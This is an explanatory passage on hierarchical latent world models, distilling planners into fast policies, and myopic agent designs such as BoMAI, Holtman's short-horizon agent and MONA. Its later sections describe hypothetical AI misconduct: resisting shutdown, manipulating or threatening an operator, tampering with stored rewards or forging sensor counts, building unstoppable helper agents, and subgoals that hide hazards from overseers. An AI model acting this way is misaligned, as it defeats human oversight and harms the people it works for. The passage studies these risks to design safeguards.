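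LeCun therefore proposes a *hierarchical JEPA*, a stack of world models in which the lower ones predict detailed states over short periods and the higher ones predict simpler states over long periods. With two levels, planning goes as follows:

1. The coarse planner searches for a sequence of abstract actions that ends in a low-cost state.
2. Each abstract action becomes a condition for the level below, for example that the ingredients are well mixed.
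3. The fine planner searches for elementary actions that meet these conditions.
4. The agent executes the first elementary action, observes the result and plans again.

LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, gives the example of travelling from an office in New York to Paris. The top-level planner minimizes the distance to Paris, and its plan begins with getting to the airport. The planner one level down minimizes the distance to the airport, so it can plan to go down to the street and take a taxi without any information about Paris.

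### Two world models with one latent space

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tests this idea with HWM, a method that adds a coarse level to existing world models such as V-JEPA 2-AC. The coarse and fine models use the same encoder, so a state predicted by one can serve as a target for the other.

The fine model F₁ predicts the result of one elementary action, while the coarse model F₂ predicts the result of a stretch of actions in a single step. An *action encoder* compresses that stretch into a few numbers, called the macro-action. The robot experiments used clips of up to four seconds from about 130 hours of recordings, with three moments picked from each clip. The action encoder compressed the robot's movements between two of these moments into four numbers, and F₂ learned to predict the latent state at the later moment. Neither F₁ nor F₂ needed rewards.

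To plan, the agent encodes the current image as a latent state s and the goal picture as a latent state g. The coarse planner then looks for macro-actions m₁ to m_H that minimise

E₂ = ‖g − F₂(m₁, …, m_H; s)‖₁

F₂(m₁, …, m_H; s) is the state that the coarse model predicts after all H macro-actions, and ‖ ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between two latent states. The state predicted after the first macro-action alone, s̃ = F₂(m₁; s), becomes the subgoal. The fine planner looks for elementary actions a₁ to a_h that minimise

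E₁ = ‖s̃ − F₁(a₁, …, a_h; s)‖₁

The final goal g does not appear in E₁, so g can influence the robot's movements only through the subgoal. In the robot experiments, each planner looked two of its own steps ahead, and both replanned after every step.

Macro-actions make the coarse search much smaller. When the coarse planner searched over full lists of elementary actions instead, success in the hardest mazes fell from 83% to 37%.

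### From 0% to 70% at moving a cup

The researchers compared HWM with flat planners, which have only the fine level, on three world models: V-JEPA 2-AC for a real robot arm, DINO-WM for pushing a T-shaped block and PLDM for mazes.

| Task | Flat planner | HWM |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 0% | 70% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 0% | 60% |
| Open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |
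| Push-T, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T, goal 50 steps away | 55% | 78% |
| Push-T, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Maze, goal 5 to 8 cells away | 100% | 100% |
| Maze, goal 9 to 12 cells away | 84% | 95% |
| Maze, goal 13 to 16 cells away | 44% | 83% |

V-JEPA 2-AC relied on intermediate pictures to move cups in earlier tests. In this test, it received only a picture of the final scene, and the flat planner failed in every trial.

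When the researchers gave the flat planner a picture of the grasp as a target, it succeeded 80% of the time with both objects. The world model could therefore predict the necessary movements, and the planner had lacked only a useful target. HWM found most of these targets by itself.

The 50 trials per object consisted of ten arrangements with five attempts each. The five attempts nearly always had the same result, so the 50 trials provide little more information than ten would. HWM's 70% success rate for the cup means that it could handle roughly seven of the ten arrangements.

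In simulation, HWM matched the flat planner's success rate with as little as a third of the planning compute. On Push-T with goals 75 steps away, HWM succeeded 61% of the time with 94 million parameters, while a flat model with 98 million succeeded 15% of the time, so HWM's advantage did not come from having more parameters. Coarse prediction also limits the build-up of errors. To predict a robot scene two seconds ahead, the fine model needed up to 16 steps and the coarse model needed one. The fine model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the coarse model beyond one and a half seconds.

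### Comparison with vision-language-action models

On the same robot, the VLA model π0.5-DROID moved the cup in 68% of trials and the box in 36%, and π0-FAST-DROID, also a VLA model, moved them in 52% and 18%. HWM did at least as well with about 1/77 as much training data.

But the comparison is uneven. HWM received a picture of the goal, while the π models received written instructions. The researchers tried seven wordings, found that "put the cup on the plate" worked, and then marked the target position with a plate. The π models also had an extra camera on the robot's wrist. HWM's two-point lead with the cup could easily be due to chance, though its lead over π0.5 with the box was 24 points.

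Octo, which uses goal pictures as HWM does, never moved either object to its target without subgoals. With the researchers' picture of the grasp, it succeeded 20% of the time with the cup and 10% with the box, so a good subgoal is not enough if the agent cannot control the arm precisely. (The π models have no drawer results because the robot destroyed the drawer during Octo's test.)

### When a coarse planner makes things worse

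*Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra et al., 2026) added a coarse level to LeWorldModel without retraining the fine level. On Push-T with goals 50 steps away, the success rate fell from 52.7% to 38.7%. It rose to 73.3% with later states from the recordings as subgoals, so the main problem was the coarse planner's choice of subgoals.

The coarse planner had found macro-actions unlike any that real movements produce, and for these the coarse model predicted an almost perfect final state, with an error of 0.011. But its prediction for the first stage, the only one passed to the fine planner, had an error of 0.347, compared with 0.081 for macro-actions from the recordings. The search had exploited errors in the coarse model, much as the household robot did when it planned to drive through a wall.

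Caselli and colleagues then restricted the search to the neighbourhood of recorded macro-actions, which raised success to 48.7%. Success rose to 64.0% when the agent also kept its original list of subgoals instead of choosing new ones along the way. For goals 75 steps away, the success rate was 22.0% with the fixed list, 32.7% with replanning, and 18.0% with the flat planner. The fixed list probably did worse than replanning because its later subgoals were too inaccurate to follow without revision.

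HWM similarly restricts each number in a macro-action to the range that was common in training. When macro-actions had fewer than four numbers, the coarse planner often failed to find a valid plan, but with many more it proposed subgoals that the fine planner struggled to reach.

### One model that predicts any number of steps

In *Beyond the Next Step*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) get some of the same benefit without subgoals. Their *variable-length* world model takes the current state and a list of actions and predicts the state after the whole list. A single prediction can cover 5 to 25 elementary actions. Training begins with the shortest lists and adds longer ones in stages.

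The planner can then divide a rollout into jumps, for example long ones first and short ones near the end. In the task where a dot moves between two rooms, it succeeded on 68% of goals 100 steps away, compared with 36% for LeWorldModel. The 68% comes from the best of five planner settings, picked after the test, but even the worst reached 52%. On Push-T at the same distance, the best setting reached only 12%, compared with 8% for LeWorldModel.

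Longer jumps reduce the build-up of prediction errors, but the planner still has to search over every elementary action. The benefit is that each predicted state corresponds to a specific sequence of actions, whereas HWM's coarse planner can propose a subgoal that no actions would reach. Du and colleagues' plans covered 25 elementary steps, the same number as LeWorldModel's, so their method improves predictions within a rollout of the same length instead of extending it.

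### A separate latent space for each level

In HWM, a subgoal describes the scene in as much detail as the fine model does. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote, give each level its own latent space and train all the levels together. The fine planner passes its predicted state through the upper level's encoder, Enc₂, and compares the result with the subgoal there:

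E₁ = ‖Enc₂(F₁(a₁, …, a_h; s)) − s̃‖²

The subgoal therefore specifies only what the upper level keeps track of. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze. The upper levels recorded its position accurately but lost much of the information about its legs, which move too quickly to predict far ahead. A subgoal could then specify a place in the maze and leave the leg movements to the lower levels.

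The flat planner succeeded 18% of the time in this maze. Success rose to 39% with two levels and 73% with three, then fell to 63% with four. The three-level version succeeded nearly twice as often as a three-level HWM with a single latent space. A flat planner that measured its distance to the goal in the third level's latent space succeeded only 22% of the time, so simpler latent states were not enough by themselves.

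Subgoals also give the fine planner a steadier signal. Zhang and colleagues measured latent distances along an expert's route in four simulated tasks. The distance to the final goal often stalled or rose, while the distance to the next subgoal fell almost continuously.

Extra levels need longer recordings, since one training example for the top level spans many elementary steps. The three-level version did badly on Push-T, probably because the recordings there are short. The method has not yet controlled a physical robot, but on recordings of real robot arms, adding a second level brought its plans closer to the human operators' movements.

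### Planning with predictions or with learned skills

Hierarchical reinforcement learning also divides a task into levels, but it usually stores behaviour instead of predictions. An *option*, for example, is a policy for one part of a task, such as opening a door, with rules for when it can start and when it should stop. A higher-level policy chooses between options, and the agent typically learns both this policy and the options from rewards.

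A macro-action in HWM is an input to the coarse model and contains no policy, so the fine planner has to work out suitable movements each time. HWM can therefore pursue a new goal without further training if its models cover the situation, whereas an agent with a fixed set of skills may lack the skill it needs. Skills are faster to use, however, because a trained policy acts without a search.

HIQL, a hierarchical reinforcement-learning method, trains one policy to pick subgoals and another to reach them, using the same value function for both. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* reports that HIQL succeeded 20% of the time on the hardest Push-T goals and 48% of the time in the hardest mazes, slightly better than the flat planners but much worse than HWM. HIQL accounts for the distant future through its value function, whereas HWM uses its coarse plan and the distance to the goal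 picture.

### Short plans that multiply

Suppose every planner looks K units ahead and each unit spans L units of the level below. With n levels, the top plan covers K × Lⁿ⁻¹ elementary steps. For three levels with K = 5 and L = 10, where an elementary step takes one second:

| Level | Length of one unit | Units planned | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 1 second | 5 | 5 seconds |
| Middle | 10 seconds | 5 | 50 seconds |
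| Coarse | 100 seconds | 5 | 500 seconds |

A flat planner would need to predict 500 states to evaluate one plan of this length. The three planners together predict 15, five for each level's candidate plan. A fourth level would extend the reach to 83 minutes and a seventh to 58 days, with each planner still looking only five units ahead. These figures assume the coarse models stay accurate over such periods, which no experiment described here has tested.

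The multiplication already happens on a small scale. At the start of the maze task, the fine planner of the three-level H-JEPA looked 10 elementary steps ahead, the middle one 20 and the top one 100. Together they made nine predictions, while the flat planner used 23 to look 115 steps ahead.

A distant outcome can change the next movement in such a system. Take the delivery robot that was stuck behind a U-shaped wall 20 metres deep, and suppose the wall is 10 metres wide. The middle planner can look 50 seconds ahead, which is long enough for the robot to walk 20 metres back, 5 metres sideways and 25 metres forward, past the closed end of the wall. The first state in this plan, 10 metres back from the wall, becomes the subgoal, so the fine planner now lowers its cost by moving away from the delivery address.

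### Where a limit would have to go

Reducing the fine planner's H from 5 to 2 would not change the robot's aims, which come from the coarse plan. It would only make the robot worse at reaching some subgoals. A rule that no planner may look more than five units ahead would not help either, because the system with a 58-day reach already meets it.

A developer who wanted to limit the system would have to start at the top level and set the limit in seconds or hours, because macro-actions can vary in length and counting them is unreliable. For example, HWM's coarse model for the robot arm was trained on clips lasting from a third of a second to four seconds.

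The top level's cost function needs the same limit as its rollout, because the distance to a goal can act like a critic. In the four-legged robot's maze, the upper levels' latent distance rose gradually along the corridors leading away from a chosen point. A top-level planner that looked only one unit ahead could therefore still use this distance to head for a goal many units away.

Limiting how many coarse steps the planner predicts also fails once a trained network chooses the subgoals. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (Xiang and Liu, 2026) replaced HWM's coarse search with a small network trained on recordings. The network receives the current state, the goal and the number of coarse steps remaining, and the coarse model turns its output into a subgoal with one prediction. Success rose by 19 to 36 percentage points on three tasks and stayed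 the same on a fourth. The network had learned from longer recordings which next state tends to lead to a given goal, so it did not need to predict the rest of the route.

Finally, the top level may be outside the agent. The people who gave V-JEPA 2-AC a series of pictures of intermediate goals acted as a coarse planner, and a language model or scheduling program could do the same. A robot whose own plans end after 500 seconds could then carry out one part of a year-long project. To limit the project, the developer would have to control the source of the robot's goals as well as the robot.

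### What an overseer could learn from subgoals

A coarse plan could make oversight easier because it describes a long period in a few states. With HWM, an overseer could see a planned grasp before the robot reaches the cup. HWM's developers trained a separate network to turn subgoals into pictures. They used these pictures only for illustration, but even blurry ones often showed the direction of movement or whether the gripper would touch something.

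The main difficulty is that higher levels discard whatever they cannot predict. Zhang and colleagues trained H-JEPA on a scene with two dots, one controlled by the agent and one that moved by itself and occasionally jumped. In pictures decoded from the higher levels, the agent's dot stayed visible while the other faded. If the second dot were a pedestrian, an overseer might be unable to tell from the coarse plan whether a robot was about to hit them.

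The fine planner is also free to choose any route to a subgoal. If the subgoal is a picture of a box on a shelf, the picture does not show what the arm will knock over on the way. In his 2026 lecture, LeCun therefore includes guardrail costs at both levels of the hierarchy. A rule against leaving the building could go at the coarse level, but a rule against hitting people would have to go at a level that still represents where people are.

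The pictures may help to detect bad plans even when the pictures themselves are hard to interpret. In tests by Caselli and colleagues, when the coarse planner exploited errors in its model, the decoded subgoals were blurred and the block's position was unclear. They became sharper once the researchers restricted the search. An overseer could have the agent stop whenever a subgoal looks unlike anything in the training data, although a clear picture would not prove that the plan is safe.

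Approving one coarse plan would not be enough, because the agent follows only the plan's first subgoal before planning again. HWM's robot arm replanned at both levels after every step, too often for a person to check each new subgoal. An automatic monitor could check each one, but it would need a way to recognise dangerous subgoals. Zhang and colleagues propose linking the upper latent states to language so that people can set goals in words. The same link might let a monitor describe subgoals, but the description could not include the pedestrian if the upper level had already discarded that information.

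## Training a fast policy to replace the planner

Planners are slow because they search again before every few movements. LeWorldModel's planner can make 45,000 predictions to choose one plan, and V-JEPA 2-AC takes 16 seconds per movement, far too long for a robot to catch a falling cup. Developers can instead train a policy to reproduce the planner's choices, a method called *amortization*. The search happens during training, and the finished policy picks each action in a single pass through a network.

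### Copying the planner's choices

The simplest method has three steps:

1. Run the planner in many situations and store each state s together with the action a*(s) that the planner chose.
2. Train a policy π to make the average of ‖π(s) − a*(s)‖² over the stored states as small as possible.
3. Switch off the planner and let the policy act.

In LeCun's architecture, training a policy to replace the planner turns slow Mode-2 planning into a fast Mode-1 skill, which LeCun describes as "compiled" into the policy. The policy can also give the planner a first guess, so that the search starts near a good plan.

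Squared error works badly when there are two good actions. Suppose a pillar blocks the way, and the planner passes it on the left in half the stored cases and on the right in the other half. The average of the two is straight ahead, so the policy with the lowest error drives into the pillar. A policy that outputs a probability distribution over actions can assign high probability to both left and right.

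A second problem is that the policy ends up in states the planner never visited. Suppose the planner always keeps a robot in the middle of a corridor. The stored states then contain no examples of steering back from the wall. A policy that is right 99% of the time on the stored states, but can't recover from a mistake, has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps.

The standard remedy is DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). The developer runs the policy, records the states it reaches, uses the planner to choose an action for each one, and retrains the policy on the old and new examples together. After a few rounds, the data include the policy's typical mistakes and how to recover from them. Labeling the states is laborious for a human teacher, but a planner can label any number of them, provided that its world model predicts well in those states.

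### Search and policy improving each other

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, turned this copying into a loop. Its policy guides a tree search towards promising moves, and training then shifts the policy towards the moves that the search tried most. Suppose the policy gives a move a probability of 20%, but the search uses 60% of its simulations on it. The policy's new target for that move is 60%, so the next search will examine it sooner and can use more simulations on the moves that follow. As in MuZero, a critic scores the positions where the search stops.

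*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) built a similar loop, BMPC, for simulated robots. It started from TD-MPC2, whose policy learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly instead of copying the planner. On an easy running task, this policy alone did about as well as the full planner, but it did far worse when it had to make a simulated humanoid or dog run. The gap also harms the planner, because the critic's estimate at the end of each three-step plan assumes that the weaker policy will take over from there.

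BMPC's policy imitates the planner instead. The planner outputs a normal distribution over actions, and training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the policy's distribution differs from the planner's. Stored planning results go out of date as the policy improves, so BMPC plans again for 20 stored states after every ten updates. This replans 0.8% of the training examples, compared with about 99% in earlier methods, and adds 10 to 20% to the training time.

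The resulting policy performed nearly as well as the planner, so it could act alone where speed matters. On the seven hardest tasks in one benchmark, BMPC needed 90,000 steps of experience on average to reach a reward that took TD-MPC2 360,000. Using the better policy only to suggest plans brought no improvement on the two tasks where Wang and colleagues tested this. The gain came from training the critic on that policy. (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues likewise found that MuZero's search helped mainly during training.)

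*TD-M(PC)²* (2025) identifies a related fault in TD-MPC2. The planner collects all the data, but the critic evaluates actions the policy would choose, which may be rare in those data. As a result, the critic persistently overestimates value, and the planner amplifies the error. The proposed fix keeps the policy close to the planner's past behaviour and takes fewer than ten lines of code.

Boyalakuntla and colleagues start from this corrected version and add their imitation of successful episodes. If G is an episode's total reward, each of its actions gets the weight

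w = exp((G − median) / standard deviation)

with an upper limit of 10. An episode one standard deviation above the median counts 2.7 times as much as a median one. Without this weighting, the average reward fell from 466 to 231 on the hurdles task and from 387 to 272 on the hard balancing task.

The best time to start training the policy to copy the planner differs between tasks. The researchers normally started after 200,000 of 3 million training steps. Waiting until step 750,000 raised the reward from 855 to 971 for crawling and from 635 to 805 for a difficult sitting task, perhaps because the planner's earlier actions were still poor examples to copy. The same delay lowered the reward for hurdles from 466 to 414. These averages over three training runs measure the policy and planner together, so they do not show how well the policy would do alone.

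### Acting without a search

Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*, removed LeWorldModel's planner altogether. Their policy learned from the actions in LeWorldModel's training recordings, not from a planner's choices. Any later moment in a recording can serve as a goal. If a recording passes through state sₜ and reaches state sₜ₊ₕ after h steps, the action aₜ is an example of how to head for sₜ₊ₕ with h steps left. The loss is

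‖π(sₜ, sₜ₊ₕ, h) − aₜ‖²

with h drawn at random between 1 and 50. The policy has 1.5 million parameters, and training takes about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. In the following tests, goals were 25 steps away and the agent had 50 steps to reach them:

| Task | Success, planner | Success, policy | Time per attempt, planner | Time per attempt, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a dot between two rooms | 84.0% | 100.0% | 10.5 s | 0.3 s |
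| Push a T-shaped block | 82.5% | 84.2% | 10.8 s | 0.3 s |
| Move a cube | 67.0% | 98.7% | 20.1 s | 9.2 s |
| Reach with an arm | 70.3% | 99.7% | 12.5 s | 1.6 s |

Choosing an action was 104 to 130 times cheaper with the policy. (The times in the table also include running the simulator, which is slow for the cube.)

The comparison favours the policy in two ways. The policy received a new observation after every step, while the planner committed to 25 actions at a time. The policy could also copy skilled behaviour, because experts had produced the recordings for three of the four tasks. The planner had to work out its own movements. The policy did worst at block-pushing, where its success rate fell from 94% for goals five steps away to 70% for goals 50 steps away. Nguyen and colleagues note that the policy does not reason about consequences several steps ahead. For tasks with irreversible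 mistakes, they suggest adding a planner that occasionally corrects the policy.

*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the world model but uses it for an easier task. A trained network proposes complete plans, and the world model predicts where each would lead and selects the best. The "critic" in the name is the world model, not a value function. The proposal network learns from recordings without rewards, using later states as goals. It can propose several different plans for the same situation.

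An experiment with the three-level H-JEPA and its four-legged robot shows why judging a plan may be easier than searching for one. H-JEPA's planner improves its plans with gradients. Over the first ten rounds of improvement, the distance between the state a plan actually reached and its subgoal fell from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 rounds it was 23.4, although the predicted distance had kept falling. In the later rounds, the planner had mostly exploited errors in the world model.

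The researchers then had the same world model rank sets of eight plans. It picked the best plan 12.0% of the time when the plans came from a long search, which is no better than chance. It did so 22.0% of the time when the network proposed the plans, and 27.0% when they were recorded actions. A model can thus compare ordinary plans even when it is not much use for improving them.

| Method | Success in the maze | Computation per attempt (trillion operations) |
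|---|---|---|
| H-JEPA's gradient search | 67.6% | 131 |
| One proposal, executed unchecked | 44.7% | 0.25 |
| World model picks from many proposals | 78.7% | 1.62 |
| Five rounds of improvement, then picks | 89.1% | 5.11 |

On the cube task and in a four-room building, a single proposal succeeded every time without being checked by the world model, so the check added nothing. In the maze, a policy acting without that check would have failed more than half the time.

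### Does the policy inherit the short horizon?

Suppose a policy only imitates a three-step planner that has no critic or distant goal. On the two routes described earlier, the planner picks route A because the cost of 10 comes at step 4, beyond its horizon. The policy also picks A, because nothing after step 3 influenced its training examples. This limit is harder to remove from the policy than from the planner. Changing H from 3 to 5 would immediately make the planner pick route B, but the policy would keep picking A until someone retrained it.

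The limit is less certain to hold in situations the examples did not cover. Suppose the planner turns away only from puddles within three steps, and the recordings rarely show puddles six steps ahead. A puddle looks similar at both distances, so the policy may turn away in both cases, even though the planner would ignore the farther puddle.

Selecting examples by their total reward can also let later outcomes influence the policy. Suppose the planner takes route A in 80% of episodes and, through random exploration, route B in the other 20%. Route A earns a total reward of −10 and route B earns −5, so the median across episodes is −10 and the standard deviation is 2. The weighting formula used by Boyalakuntla and colleagues would give A's episodes a weight of 1 and B's the maximum of 10. A policy that matched the weighted examples would choose B 71% of the time, even though the planner it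 imitated did not account for the later outcomes that make B better.

Two experiments by Nguyen and colleagues provide indirect evidence about imitation, since neither policy copied a planner. Policies trained only on goals up to five steps away still reached 81.5% of goals 25 steps away in the two-room task and 46.5% in the block-pushing task. Training on goals up to 50 steps away raised these figures to 100% and 85%. The shorter training range made the policies less capable, but they still headed for goals beyond that range.

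The other experiment shows that a fast controller can still have a deadline. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to write a plan of five blocks of actions, look at the world model's prediction, and revise the plan three times. This takes 20 predictions instead of 45,000. The original loss mainly rewarded being at the goal at the end of the fifth block, so the network learned to arrive then, even when the goal was one block away. In the block-pushing task, it succeeded 88% of the time when it executed the whole plan, but only 52% when it replanned after every block of actions, because each new plan moved the deadline back. Giving it four times as many steps did not help, because it kept approaching the goal without arriving.

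Bansal and colleagues call this "horizon-reset procrastination". They fixed it by training the network to reach the goal as early as the recorded run did, which raised the success rate with constant replanning to 94%. The deadline learned in training had persisted, but it did not make the agent stop aiming for the goal after five blocks.

The short limit disappears if a long-run critic takes part in the training. TD-MPC2 includes the critic's estimate directly in the policy's loss. BMPC trains its policy only to imitate a planner (plus a term that keeps the policy's actions varied), but that planner adds a critic's estimate to the score of every three-step plan. With a high discount factor, most of the score comes from that estimate, so the policy copies choices that depend mostly on what happens after the plan ends. Wang and colleagues improved results by retraining the critic, which supports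 this, though they did not measure how far ahead the policy optimizes. Mode-1 skills in LeCun's agent would inherit long-run aims in the same way, since the critic also scores the plans that they copy.

Later fine-tuning on task reward can remove the limit, even if earlier training used no critic. Suppose the imitating policy chooses route A 90% of the time and route B 10% of the time, for an average cost of 9.5. Reinforcement learning makes actions with better-than-average results more likely. Route B is 4.5 better than this average and route A is 0.5 worse, so each update shifts the policy towards B. This works only if the policy sometimes tries B, because otherwise it can't discover that B is better.

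Dreamer 4 is the closest thing to a real example, because its policy imitated human players before it learned from rewards. But those players had long-term goals, so it can't show how quickly a policy would lose a short-range objective. Fine-tuning only on rewards within the original three steps would avoid the most direct way of giving the policy a longer-range objective. The policy might still develop one, since the one-step learners that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested began to act for later rewards once an outer loop selected among them.

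Developers could test whether a policy inherits the planner's limit by training it on a three-step planner's choices, then offering it routes that each have a large cost at step 3, 4 or 10. A policy that inherited the limit would avoid only the route with the cost at step 3. Repeating the test after adding a critic, and again after fine-tuning, would show when the policy began to avoid the later costs.

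### What remains to inspect and edit

With an explicit planner, a developer can add a guardrail cost, and the next plan will take it into account. A policy that has replaced the planner has no cost to edit. The developer must add the guardrail to the planner, relabel the examples and retrain, and even then the policy only approximates the safer behaviour. Some of the faster designs keep more of the planner than others:

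| Design | What an overseer can read before the agent acts | What a developer can change without retraining |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel's planner | Predicted states and cost of every plan | Goal, cost terms and H |
| CriticJEPA | Predicted states and cost of every proposal | Goal and the cost terms used for choosing |
| LePlanner | One plan and its predicted states | Goal |
| Nguyen and colleagues' policy | The next action | Goal and time limit |

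A guardrail in CriticJEPA could reject dangerous proposals without being able to generate safe ones. If every proposed route took a robot with a knife close to a child, the robot would need a rule that made it stop.

Readable predictions can also be wrong. Bansal and colleagues trained a decoder to turn LePlanner's predicted states into pictures. In one episode of the two-room task, the pictures showed the dot stuck at the wall, but the real dot went through the doorway. The prediction was accurate for the first block, which is the only part LePlanner executes when it replans constantly.

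A developer can recover some oversight by keeping the world model to check the policy's plans. Before each action, the policy proposes its next five steps, the model predicts the results, and the robot stops if a predicted state violates a guardrail. This takes five predictions, so it would hardly slow the robot down. But the check covers only those five steps, and a policy that has learned from a critic or from task reward may be choosing actions for their effects much later.

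## Designs whose objective ends at a fixed time

A short rollout does not limit an agent's objective if a critic, a coarse planner or later training lets distant outcomes influence its choices. Three proposals limit the objective itself, while leaving the agent free to learn as much about the future as it can:

| Design | Outcomes that count when the agent picks an action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
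| Boxed myopic agent | Rewards in the current episode | Stays fixed until the episode ends |
| Short-time-horizon agent | Rewards over the next N steps | Moves forward with every action |
| Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval | The reward for this action, including an overseer's approval | Comes right after each action |

### The boxed myopic agent

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI, which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer ends the episode before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0. Episodes also end if they reach a time limit.

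At step j of an episode with m steps, numbered from 0, BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise

V = E[rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + rₘ₋₁]

where r is the reward at each step and E is the average over the futures its world model predicts, weighted by their probability. Rewards in later episodes do not appear in the sum.

The deadline removes a reason to seek power. A very capable agent with an ordinary long-run objective could get the most reward by seizing control of the computer that issues its rewards and removing anyone who might interfere. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until the episode is over. By then BoMAI has received every reward that counts toward its objective, so gaining power outside the room would not increase its reward.

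The world model has no such limit and learns from all past episodes. Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently advanced agent to infer that an outside world exists without ever observing it. They intend their argument to hold even for an omniscient agent.

To learn, BoMAI sometimes lets a human mentor pick the actions for a whole episode. It is more likely to do this when it expects to learn more, and the probability falls towards zero over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true description of the world. Guaranteeing this takes an enormous set of hypotheses, such as all computable worlds, so the algorithm is far too slow to run.

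The deadline works only if the world model has learned correctly what a reward is. Suppose one model predicts the number the operator types, while another predicts the number stored in the computer's memory, which someone could change after the episode. If nobody has ever changed the stored number, both models fit the data equally well. An agent that used the second model might trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later overwrites the stored rewards.

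BoMAI favours the first model by penalising models for the memory they use during an episode. A model that needs n memory cells starts with a weight proportional to βⁿ, where β lies between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, ten extra cells make the starting weight about a thousand times smaller. Memory used between episodes is not penalised, so a model can keep its representation of the outside world fixed during an episode and update it afterwards. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to track those events during the episode, which uses penalised memory.

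Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if nothing the agent causes outside the room can affect the current episode's rewards. They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. The theorem assumes that any highly accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true model. The evidence for this assumption is indirect. On a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, the better agents used more memory in larger environments. The theorem also assumes that nobody tampers with the computer, and the design needs a room that lets no information out.

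A guarantee about an agent's eventual behavior gives little assurance about its early episodes, when it could already do harm. Cohen and colleagues expect, by intuition rather than proof, that BoMAI will learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough to make elaborate plans for the outside world.

Inside the room, BoMAI has good reason to influence the operator. It earns reward for convincing answers, so they need to be correct only where the operator could spot an error. Cohen and colleagues suggest using later episodes to ask for the best argument against an earlier proposal. BoMAI could also threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that it would need the operator's help to carry out the threat, so the operator could prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving. This would not protect against dangerous advice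 that the operator mistakes for good advice.

### Holtman's short-time-horizon agent

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) distinguishes the *learning world*, where an agent acts and gathers data, from the *planning world*, a simulation in which it works out what to do. At every step, the agent builds a new planning world that starts from the present state and uses the learned world model, L, to predict what follows.

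In the short-time-horizon agent, the planning world lasts only N steps, although the agent goes on acting indefinitely. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected value of

R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᴺ⁻¹R_N

where R₁ to R_N are the rewards for those N steps and γ is the discount factor. It then takes the action this policy recommends for the present state. Holtman calls the planner *counterfactual* because its planning world is wrong on purpose. L may predict accurately for thousands of steps, but the planning world contains nothing after step N.

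This is model-predictive control without a terminal cost, chosen for safety instead of speed. The definition guarantees that the agent will never put resources into a new capability that benefits it only after more than N steps. Holtman expects this to make the agent's actions easier to oversee. Mistakes in the reward function about events in the far future would also have no immediate effect on safety. In an all-out conflict with the agent, people could exploit its short-sightedness, for instance by preparing a countermeasure that takes effect only after N steps.

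The guarantee holds only if the reward function scores just what happens during the N steps. The delivery robot's cost function did not meet this condition, because it scored progress towards a distant goal.

Another weakness of the moving deadline is that it can give the agent a reason to resist shutdown. Suppose N is 10 and people intend to switch the agent off for good at step 15. At step 1 the agent plans for steps 1 to 10, so the shutdown makes no difference to it. At step 6 it plans for steps 6 to 15, and it can gain reward by preventing the shutdown. BoMAI has no such reason to resist being switched off between episodes, because none of the rewards it is maximising come after that point.

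Holtman has a separate design for this problem, in which the agent plans in a simulation where pressing the stop button does nothing. The agent therefore has no direct reason to stop people from pressing it, but it may still have an indirect one. If the agent could get more reward by threatening people, its model might predict that they would give in more readily once it had blocked their access to the button.

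An agent with a short horizon could also build a second agent to help it within the N steps. The objective gives it no reason to limit the helper to the same horizon or switch it off afterwards. Holtman discusses such helpers in connection with the stop button, since they would probably lack one, and considers the general problem of stopping them unsolved.

An objective that ends at a fixed time also doesn't rule out cheating that raises the reward immediately. Suppose a sensor counts the paperclips a factory makes, and the agent's reward is the number the sensor sends. If the agent could forge an astronomically large count, it would try even with a 1% chance of success. Holtman suggests capping the reward, for example at 5,000 per step, which limits the total gain over ten steps to 50,000. Alarms around the sensor could then trigger a penalty of 200 times the largest possible gain. Even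 if the agent had a 99% chance of avoiding the alarms, the expected penalty would be twice the most it could gain.

### Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval

The third design, MONA, is a way of training a policy and needs no explicit world model or planner. It targets *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. The danger grows when a hack takes several steps, because an early step can disable the checks on a later one. Ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) makes an action more likely if high rewards follow at any later point in the episode. MONA instead trains the agent to choose the action a in state s that maximises

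r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later.

The approval r_A plays the same role as the critic's estimate in a one-step planner, but it comes from the overseer's judgement instead of observed outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if r_A equals the true value of the next state under the best possible policy, the one-step agent acts optimally over the whole task. If r_A is based on an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. MONA can therefore produce far-sighted behaviour. The agent may know more about the future than the overseer does, but training gives it no incentive to use that knowledge unless doing so also increases its immediate reward or approval.

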